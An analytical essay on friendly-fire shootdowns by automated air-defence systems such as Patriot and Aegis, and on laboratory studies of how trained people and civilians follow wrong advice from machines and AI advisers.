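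Whether 31 per cent is low enough to hold fire depends on how many people a missile might kill. Ding recalls that a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, after a timing error in Patriot's software prevented an interception. If every missile killed 28 people and every friendly jet carried two, firing would save lives on average whenever the label was more than about 7 per cent likely to be right. Few missiles kill so many, so the real threshold is higher, but the calculation helps to explain why an army might prefer crews who shoot quickly. It leaves out the option of taking a few more seconds to look, which the Army's training discouraged.

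### False missiles from friendly radars

Postol proposed that Patriot's own radars had created false missile targets, so some of the false labels may have had little to do with how an aircraft was flying. According to Ding, when Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses produced the trajectory of a ballistic missile that did not exist.

A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it timed the echo of a nearby radar's pulse instead, it would calculate the wrong distance. A series of such errors could look like an object moving far faster than the aircraft.

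This would explain how the computers classified a jet as a much faster missile. It could also partly reconcile Central Command's account of White's death, in which his jet was misidentified, with Hawley's description of a phantom track. If Postol is right, the radars were following a real aircraft but plotted a false missile from its echoes.

Hawley's account is the best support for the theory, because he studied the incidents for the Army and read the inquiry documents. But he does not say where the interference came from, so his account supports the idea of a phantom missile but does not confirm that neighbouring Patriots caused it. Riggs's reports of false tracks before and after the shootdown also fit the theory, though they would fit other faults too.

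The data that could settle the question may not exist, because Riggs reported that none of the recorders in Echo's battalion were working. The Defense Science Board's task force heard a briefing in March 2004 titled "Additional Assessment of F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident", but its public summary does not mention interference.

The theory does not explain the Tornado shootdown, because the aircraft's real flight path met the computer's criteria for a missile. Ding considers ghost tracks hard to foresee, but says the Tornado's misclassification was a known danger. Quoting the defence analyst Paul Scharre, he notes that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or added it to operator training.

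### How operators became monitors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, sent out an email asking how to make Patriot operators vigilant at the right time, when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached Hawley, who told his director that the shootdowns had not surprised him. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning about automation in air defence, but had failed to persuade the Army. A warrant officer who had worked on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley claims a little less, writing that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make, but not when or how often.

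Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. He argued that the trouble started with the designers. As Patriot took on new threats over 25 years, engineers gave more of the work to the computer and left the operators with whatever it could not handle. Nobody worked out exactly what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them.

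The operators' job changed from controlling each step to supervising a machine that did most of the work. Hawley argues that people are very poor at this. Staying alert is hard when nothing unusual happens for hours, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem unnecessary. Operators therefore stop following events closely, and when something goes wrong they have to work out what is happening before they can decide what to do, which is the minute of panic Vane had described.

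The Army had also given crews little reason to be suspicious. A series of tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training never included that information. According to Hawley, the Army assumed without testing that operators could compensate for the fault.

Specialists had been reviewing how people worked with Patriot since the 1980s under MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. They concentrated on controls, symbols and questionnaires. When operators struggled in tests, the usual response was to call it an isolated training problem and promise to fix it later. Most of those promises were not kept. Hawley found no mention of USS Vincennes in the programme's Patriot documents, although his field had discussed that shootdown widely and the ship's combat system had much in common with Patriot.

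Hawley concluded that the crews had shown automation bias. His evidence is strong on why the Army had crews who trusted the computer, but weaker on what happened at the consoles, because Vane had asked him not to dissect the incidents again. It is unclear whether the crew that shot down the Tornado had time to check the label. Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than 10 seconds, while the Ministry of Defence gives about a minute. A minute would have let someone open the speed data and consider it, but with less than 10 seconds, the crew may have been able only to follow the computer.

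### Why drills did not build judgement

The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up a battery and set it up elsewhere. They learned a sequence of steps, practised it and passed a test on it. Hawley quotes the Army's inquiry, which criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The crews thought they were ready for combat because they were good at the routines, and their commanders thought so too because the tests measured only those routines.

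A drill of this kind teaches an operator what to do once a missile symbol appears, but gives no practice in deciding whether the symbol is right. To practice that, trainees need cases in which the computer is wrong and they have to find out for themselves. The Defense Science Board asked for training with "unbriefed surprises", according to an extract from its full report that Hawley quotes. Hawley compares drilled operators to the software they supervise, since both cope with familiar situations and fail in ambiguous ones.

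The Army had made this worse after the 1991 Gulf War by cutting training and using less experienced crews. It often put newcomers in the two most important places, the battery's control station and the battalion headquarters above it.

Ding doubts that experience would have helped much. He thinks the IFF problems left operators with very little time or information to overrule the computer. He blames the way the Pentagon buys software, in which officials fix the requirements at the start, the contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the result when it is too late to change the design. Hawley told him about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

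Hawley makes the same criticism of procurement, so he and Ding disagree mainly about what better crews could do with their existing equipment. Alpha Battery reportedly caught the error with the same type of equipment as Echo, which counts against Ding's view, although Alpha had more time. Training helps most when a crew has some time and other data to examine, and Echo may have had neither.

### The reforms that lasted and those that faded

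The quickest and most drastic change was to the batteries' authority to fire. Hawley writes that after White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took that authority away, even for self-defence. From then on, a crew needed specific permission for each engagement. Echo reportedly still had authority to fire on its own the next day, so the order may have taken time to reach everyone.

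The order made another shootdown of a friendly aircraft much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have kept crews from firing in time. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

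The Army also produced new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct faults that had appeared in Iraq. With it, the Army introduced a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, where a larger team would take over the decision to fire. According to Hawley, the Army was accepting that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle. The new centre was modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, the kind of room in which Captain Rogers's crew had mistaken an airliner for a fighter.

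Soldiers trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 for a test of the new arrangement, but they completed the scheduled training without reaching the required standard. In the test, fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that led to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links. Testers rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the results less informative about real combat.

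The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than its training standard prepared them for. This finding was mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units. The evaluators could require a plan to correct faulty equipment, but decided they had no authority to require one for faulty training.

Several changes were still in place in 2017. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, more people reviewed a decision to fire, and trainees studied incidents like those of 2003 to learn how to question a track's classification. But Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and had mostly added new material to old courses. Soldiers still left the consoles before they became really proficient. Errors of the 2003 kind still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley was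 not a neutral judge of the reforms, since he had worked on them and had long argued for better training, but his account of the 2006 test is unflattering to a project that included his own recommendations.

### The Army's way and the Navy's

Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things automatically. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis, and describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

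| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | By hand, or in one automatic mode | By hand, or under separate rules for IFF queries, identity labels and removing false tracks |
| The computer finds threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | A setting called Auto SM |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | A setting called Auto-Special |
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in the Army's 2002 manual | Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when the computer could do it |

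The paper attributes the difference to training, staffing and written policy, but the two services' tasks also differ. The Army justified its default in its manual by pointing out how little time a ballistic missile leaves for a decision. A cruiser also has far more people to examine a track than a Patriot van with two operators. Some of what looks like institutional trust in machines may be due to a faster target and a smaller crew.

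The contrast between the services is also less clear in the Tornado case. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode that required a person to approve each engagement, and that the operator accepted the computer's false identification. This conflicts with Hawley's view that the Army's reliance on automatic mode caused both shootdowns. If Scharre is right, a person was already in charge of the first fatal shot but lacked a reason to doubt the identification, or a habit of doubting it, before approving the engagement.

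Kahn and colleagues use Vincennes to show that the Navy's approach has its own risks. Their claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to trust it is only partly right, because the track's label was "unknown assumed enemy" and the crew did not particularly distrust the computer. Golf Whiskey, the officer in charge of the air picture, relied on his colleagues. Human control failed in 1988, but not because the crew was biased against automation.

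### More human control and the lesson of 1988

The Defense Science Board wanted people to have more influence over whether to launch after the computer had labeled a target. Aboard Vincennes, several people already had that influence, and one of them made the evidence worse by wrongly reporting that the aircraft was diving. Rear Admiral Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

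An automatic system might also have shot down the airliner, which was flying straight towards the ship from a military airfield and had been labelled an assumed enemy. Whether Aegis would have fired depends on the rules someone had entered beforehand. Broad criteria could have led it to fire and kill the passengers, just as the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

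The task force also asked for better displays, and the 1988 shootdown strongly supports that recommendation. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He remembered "literally screaming" at his boss about it, having served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. He lost the argument, and Admiral Crowe suggested a similar display only after the airliner was shot down. Ding points out that the 153-page official report never mentions RCA.

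Scharre argues more generally for keeping people involved, because different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, while many copies of one program can all fail in the same way at once. The two episodes offer some support for this. Alpha Battery held its fire and Echo did not, and Captain Carlson aboard USS Sides judged the airliner harmless while Rogers prepared to shoot.

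But Carlson kept his doubts to himself. Disagreement is useful only if it reaches the person who decides, and a second operator adds little if he relies on the first one's judgment. Suppose an operator catches half of all false labels. Adding an equally good operator who judges independently would raise the total to three-quarters, but it would stay at half if the second operator accepted whatever the first reported. At the 2003 error rate, with two friendly aircraft falsely labelled and fired on, the independent check would reduce losses from one aircraft a month to one every two months of such a war.

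Human control also has a drawback when the threat is real. Hawley warns that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on checking every step, and he accepts that Patriot needs a highly automatic mode for such attacks. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time. A crew would then have to let the computer act quickly against some tracks while doubting its information about others.

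For that reason, some analysts look beyond the moment of firing. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, argues that human control of such weapons is most effective when it spans the whole targeting process. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, similarly places the main risks in design and says that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system is fielded. This describes the Tornado case well. By the time its crew began their descent, others had already chosen the missile criteria, planned the return route and sent the battery into the field without Mode 1 codes.

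Earlier decisions explain the Vincennes shootdown less completely than the Patriot ones. Decisions about displays, labels and the captain's team made the mistake more likely, but Golf Whiskey, the officer coordinating air defense, could still have checked the reported dive before Captain Rogers turned the firing key.

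## 1990 to 2026: experiments on people given wrong information by a machine

Investigators study shootdowns because something went wrong, but nobody opens an inquiry when a crew given false evidence holds its fire and the aircraft lands safely. The public knows of Alpha Battery's restraint in 2003 only because unnamed soldiers told a reporter about it.

The records from Vincennes and the Patriot batteries therefore cannot show how often trained people act on false evidence. US ships in the Gulf might have received one false report of a diving aircraft and fired, or a hundred and fired once. The file on Flight 655 would look the same either way. (Known nuclear false alarms are skewed in the opposite direction, since none of them led to a launch.)

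An experimenter can measure how often people follow wrong information from a machine by deciding in advance when the machine will be wrong and recording what everyone does, including those who ignore the machine. Running the same task without the machine shows how many mistakes people would have made anyway.

### The Navy's simulated cruiser

The US Navy's research began with the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace it to two opposite mistakes in the Gulf. The captain of USS Stark did not fire at an aircraft that then attacked his ship, and the captain of USS Vincennes fired at a harmless one. Simply making captains slower or quicker to shoot would have prevented one disaster and made the other more likely.

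The researchers put naval officers in a simulated combat information centre and gave them deliberately ambiguous information about aircraft approaching the ship. The aircraft were of uncertain origin, and some ignored warnings. Hutchins and colleagues use altitude as an example of the ambiguity. Officers generally do not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. An officer with complete information would weigh about twelve such variables, and two or three are rarely enough to determine whether an aircraft is a threat.

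In the first tests, officers used displays like those already in use on ships. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, list the mistakes that experienced officers made, many of which resemble those made aboard the Vincennes in 1988. Officers confused track numbers, for example recalling 7003 as 7033, remembered a climbing track as a descending one, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a track throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later.

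These officers made their mistakes in a simulator, where nobody was shooting at them. This makes each of the competing explanations for what happened aboard Vincennes more believable, but it does not settle which is right. The paper does not report how often the officers made these mistakes. The scenarios also cannot show how often officers followed a machine that was wrong, because they relied on ambiguity rather than a set number of machine errors.

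The researchers then designed a new display. It plotted a track's altitude against its distance from the ship over time, so an officer could see a climb without remembering earlier readings. A refined version had an arrow showing whether altitude was rising, steady or falling, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested after the shootdown. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, and what an officer had to assume to believe it. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon.

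Eight expert teams, each built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tested an early version of the display. Each team played two scenarios with it and two without it. With the display, teams identified more of the important tracks in the early and middle parts of a scenario, but not near the end, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to defend the ship in time against an imminent threat, and they spent less time passing basic sensor data to one another by voice, which is how the false report of a dive reached Captain Rogers.

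The display did not change how often teams warned aircraft or illuminated them with radar. Some experts who scored the runs suggested that officers with a clearer picture might have seen no need for such provocative steps, but the scores cannot show whether that was the reason.

A bigger gap is that the team scored warnings, illuminations and defensive actions against threats, but not mistaken shots at harmless aircraft. The results are therefore good evidence that the display would help a captain in the same position as the USS Stark's, but weaker evidence that it would have saved Flight 655. Officers did rate the panel of evidence highly as a way to avoid such mistakes. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes the programme's last phase, which aimed to combine the display with training.

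### Students with a computer monitor

Psychologists working on aviation tested this more directly, by making the machine err. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

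Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a false instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

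On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65 per cent, and almost a quarter followed all six. They also missed 41 per cent of the events that the monitor failed to announce. Students without a monitor missed only 3 per cent of the same events, so the lapses came from having the monitor, not from general inattention.

The students estimated that the monitor was right about 82 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94 per cent, yet they still followed it when the gauges contradicted it. Those who followed the most false instructions also tended to agree that the monitor had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. They seem to have stopped checking these themselves, which does not require much trust in the monitor.

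Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the two groups should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But students with the monitor did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The monitor itself had handled 88 correctly, so the students using it added almost nothing to its performance. That might be a good result for routine work, but it is a poor one for an air defence crew if the events the machine gets wrong include an airliner.

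### Pilots and soldiers

Students had no professional training, so researchers repeated the work with pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

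The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had never appeared. Several of the Vincennes crew did something similar when they recalled an early dive. The pilots had not been in a battle and nobody had died, so neither fear nor guilt is needed to explain such memories.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not eliminate it. This fits the Army's experience with Patriot drills, and the gunfight was such a competing task for the crew of Vincennes.

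Studies of soldiers using identification aids have been much smaller. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech study, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets. They wore goggles that dimmed their sight to varying degrees and used an electronic identification aid that was more reliable in some trials than in others. The aid's reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed, but with only twelve soldiers, anything short of a large effect could have gone undetected. This result also concerns failures to hit an enemy, whereas Lieutenant White died because a Patriot crew fired on a friendly aircraft.

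### A robot that guessed

Later experiments replaced the monitor with an AI adviser. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then with 423 adults online. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

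The robot could not process images. It disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right. Before the task, it told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time and the online adults 67 per cent. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. The students' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of their final answers were right when the robot disagreed. For the online adults, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They changed their decisions on whether to fire about as often as their identifications.

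The adviser's appearance made little difference, which suggests that a missile symbol on a Patriot screen would not need to look human to be persuasive. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence on the students than a projection of it. A plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed 65 per cent of the online adults' answers, compared with 68 per cent for a humanoid.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot did not deserve the trust it got, but participants could not know that, and changing their answers was more reasonable than it looks. Their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 per cent. If someone that unsure believes the robot is right 75 per cent of the time, the chance that their first answer was correct falls to about 29 per cent when the robot disagrees, so switching makes sense. The 75 per cent is invented, but the online adults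 did rate the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, and nothing in the task would have corrected it, since they could not look at the symbol again or find out whether earlier answers had been right.

The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred to anyone who sounded sure.

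### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared advice from an AI with advice from a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, the AI or the analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was either well tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random.

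People switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for the human analyst when told that the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when told that the adviser was still in testing. So at least some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to an adviser, like Golf Whiskey's aboard Vincennes.

The estimated chance that people would change their answer on an AI's advice was highest, at 25 per cent, among those with a middling knowledge of AI. It was 20 per cent among those who knew least and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that the middle group knew enough to trust AI but too little to see its limits. Their measure counts changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean more errors.

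The participants were also poor at the task. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how an experienced radar operator would behave.

### Cadets at West Point

The best recent comparison of civilians with people in military training is *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

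The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8 per cent of cases and civilians in 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. As a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, these switches made up 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians.

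These figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it could mislead only people who had started with the right answer. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent. If each group was as accurate in the test as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 11 per cent of the time when given wrong advice, and civilians about 35 per cent. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it makes the cadets' advantage look larger than the original figures do.

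The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but it appears to have counted participants as rejecting the advice when they already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI and the participant agreed. The figure is therefore weak evidence that cadets were as prone as civilians to distrust a machine that was right.

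Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and familiarity with AI may explain their lower error rate, but accept that their study cannot prove it. The two groups differed in several ways that could have affected the result. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets took it three years later and had chosen a military career. They were also undergraduates who had never worked a shift at an air defence console.

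### Why the rates differ so much

The table sets the experiments side by side. The Holbrook figures include some cases in which the robot happened to be right.

| Experiment | Participants | When the machine was wrong | How often people followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first study | 40 students with a monitor | Six false instructions among about 94 | 65% of false instructions |
| Skitka, second study | 144 students, alone or in pairs | Six false instructions | 54% of false instructions |
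| Holbrook and colleagues, first study | 135 students | Random; disagreed in half of trials | 58% of disagreements |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second study | 423 adults online | Random; disagreed in half of trials | 67% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues, civilians | 702 young adults | Random | 18% of trials with wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 236 cadets | Random | 8% of trials with wrong advice |

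How often people acted on a machine's mistakes varied between experiments, partly because the experimenters counted different things. The tasks also differed in how easily a person could check the machine. The West Point cadets had a picture and a guide in front of them and nothing else to do. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image. Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen, yet they followed most of the false instructions, probably because the joystick task took up their attention.

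Having the evidence available is not enough if people are too busy to look at it, as the officers on Vincennes were. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was more like Holbrook's participants, with little to go on besides the computer's label and the track's speed.

The later studies confirm the main finding of the 1990s, that people make avoidable errors by following machines. They also qualify it by showing that people with relevant training or knowledge can do much better than students picked for convenience, and that a human adviser can be as persuasive as a machine. Training does not remove the problem, though. According to Skitka's report, a companion study at NASA found the same errors among pilots working in two-person crews.

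### What reduced the errors

Telling people that a machine may be wrong had little effect. Skitka's students knew that the monitor was imperfect, and the robot itself told Holbrook's participants that it could be wrong. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as thoroughly tested instead of still in testing raised switching by less than two percentage points. The description influenced the West Point cadets more than the matched civilians, and the cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested. A label stating a system's reliability may therefore help mainly people who have learned what testing means.

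Skitka's second study compared several remedies, using the same flight task with 144 students. Half of the crews had one person and half had two. Some students learned only that they could check the monitor's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned how to prevent the two typical errors, which were missing what the machine fails to report and following its instructions when they are wrong. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

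| Training | False instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the monitor | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check it | 3.31 |
| Taught about the typical errors and told to check | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors was the only measure that made a significant difference. It cut the number of false instructions they followed by about a third, but did not help them notice events that the monitor had failed to announce. The order to check and the word on the screen had no measurable effect. Perhaps people soon stop noticing a prompt that appears with every instruction when nearly all the instructions are correct.

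Adding a second crew member made no difference either, although two independent checkers should have caught far more errors. The second person in this experiment also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so neither person was free to concentrate on checking. Military crews are often in the same position. An extra officer is likely to help only if that officer has time to question the machine's information and is explicitly assigned to do so.

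There is less direct evidence on training with planted failures, in which instructors deliberately introduce machine errors so that trainees learn to catch them. The closest comes from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This suggests that trainees should experience failures before combat, and that crews need this training more with a very reliable system than with a poor one. But the finding does not show how long people stay cautious when they go from a machine of varying accuracy back to one that is almost always right.

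Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues recommend studying a compulsory period of deliberation, or giving advice only when someone asks for it. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues' own results give some reason for caution, since their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed.

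None of these experiments varied time alone. In the nine-country survey, participants switched their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to make an identification and still deferred, because waiting gave them nothing new to look at. Extra time probably helps when people can use it to get better evidence, as Alpha Battery's officers reportedly did.

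### What a laboratory leaves out

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously, and most said they did. But the researchers acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful, did not resemble real military procedures and did not involve experts.

Real danger could change the results in either direction. A Patriot crew may die if it ignores a real missile, a risk the students did not face, so fear could make a crew readier to believe the machine. But the prospect of killing someone could make people more careful. In both of Holbrook's experiments, people were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, even though the deaths were imaginary.

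The errors were also unrealistically frequent, which probably makes people look too cautious in the laboratory results. About one in 16 of the monitor's instructions was false, and the AI advisers were wrong far more often. At the 2003 Patriot rate of one error per 20,500 friendly sorties, an experimenter would have to show crews 205,000 aircraft to see ten errors. If Lyell and Coiera are right that steady accuracy makes people less careful, operators of a system that rarely fails may be easier to mislead than the students were.

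Participants in the advice experiments also never learned the results of their decisions during the test, so Holbrook's robot could be wrong six times in a row without losing credibility. Real operators sometimes do learn the results, and Echo Battery's officers reportedly stopped trusting their screens after one fatal mistake.

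## 2020 to 2026: later shootdowns and what they repeat

Four later shootdowns help show whether militaries learned the lessons of 1988 and 2003. An Iranian crew destroyed a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, a US Navy cruiser shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters in March 2026. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft targeted it. Investigators have published findings only on the first two, so little is known about what misled the people who fired in 2026.

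### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. A few hours later, an air defence crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it.

The crew was expecting American retaliation, possibly by cruise missile. Iran had not closed its airspace, however, and other airliners left Tehran that morning.

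Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board traced the mistake to a mobile launcher, a vehicle with its own radar and missiles. According to the board's final report of March 2021, the crew had moved the vehicle without properly realigning its radar with north, so every direction on the screen was wrong by about 105 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west from the airport, but it appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

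The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The board found that he fired without the approval he needed. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The board's timeline shows a longer interval, though still less than a minute, between his report and the first launch.

Of the three kinds of false evidence, this case is closest to a misclassified track, because the error came from the machine and the operator apparently read the screen correctly. The fit is imperfect because the machine showed only a false direction, and it was the operator who misidentified the track.

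If the alignment was the only fault, the screen still showed evidence that the object was an airliner. Rotating a radar picture does not change an object's distance, speed or height, so the aircraft would have appeared to be climbing, as Flight 655 did on Vincennes's consoles. Any other departing airliner that the crew tracked after moving the launcher would also have appeared in the wrong place. With more time, an operator who knew where the airport was might have noticed this.

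Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, rejected Iran's report as inadequate, as did Ukraine. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report gave little evidence for its account of why the crew fired. Ukraine's foreign minister called it an attempt to hide the true causes. Both governments also wanted to know why Iran had left its airspace open. A Canadian forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for recklessness and incompetence.

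The account of the misaligned radar is plausible, but it comes from the Iranian authorities, who had an interest in blaming a small crew. The tapes from Vincennes are stronger evidence because they contradicted the account of the US Navy, which released them.

### USS Gettysburg's night in the Red Sea

USS Gettysburg is a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes and also carries Aegis. In December 2024 it was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group was fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen.

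At about 23:25 GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea), Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the carrier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the two people on board watched the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone or cruise missile. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit.

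About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet, which had just refueled from the first. The second jet's pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. According to Air Force Times, the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it. Nobody died or suffered a major injury (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

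Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect missiles. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. That evening, American aircraft had struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

The crew also had a poor idea of which friendly aircraft were flying. Gettysburg had arrived in the Red Sea on 18 December and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. It took no part in planning the strike. The carrier's air wing prepared an air defence briefing that did not reach every unit, and commanders then reassigned some strike aircraft to hunt incoming drones and missiles. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, and he called his superiors to object.

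As the jets came back, some radio messages went unanswered, and people aboard Gettysburg concluded that every friendly aircraft had landed. That mistake could have been enough to get the two Super Hornets fired on, because any aircraft still flying towards the carrier would have looked like an enemy.

### Faults the operators did not know about

Three sources of information could have corrected the crew's picture, and all three were unreliable.

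One was Link 16, the radio network American ships and aircraft use to share their tracks. Aircraft also use it to report their own position and identity. Investigators found that its performance aboard Gettysburg had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks. On the evening of the shootdown it was down for about three hours and came back a little after 9 p.m.

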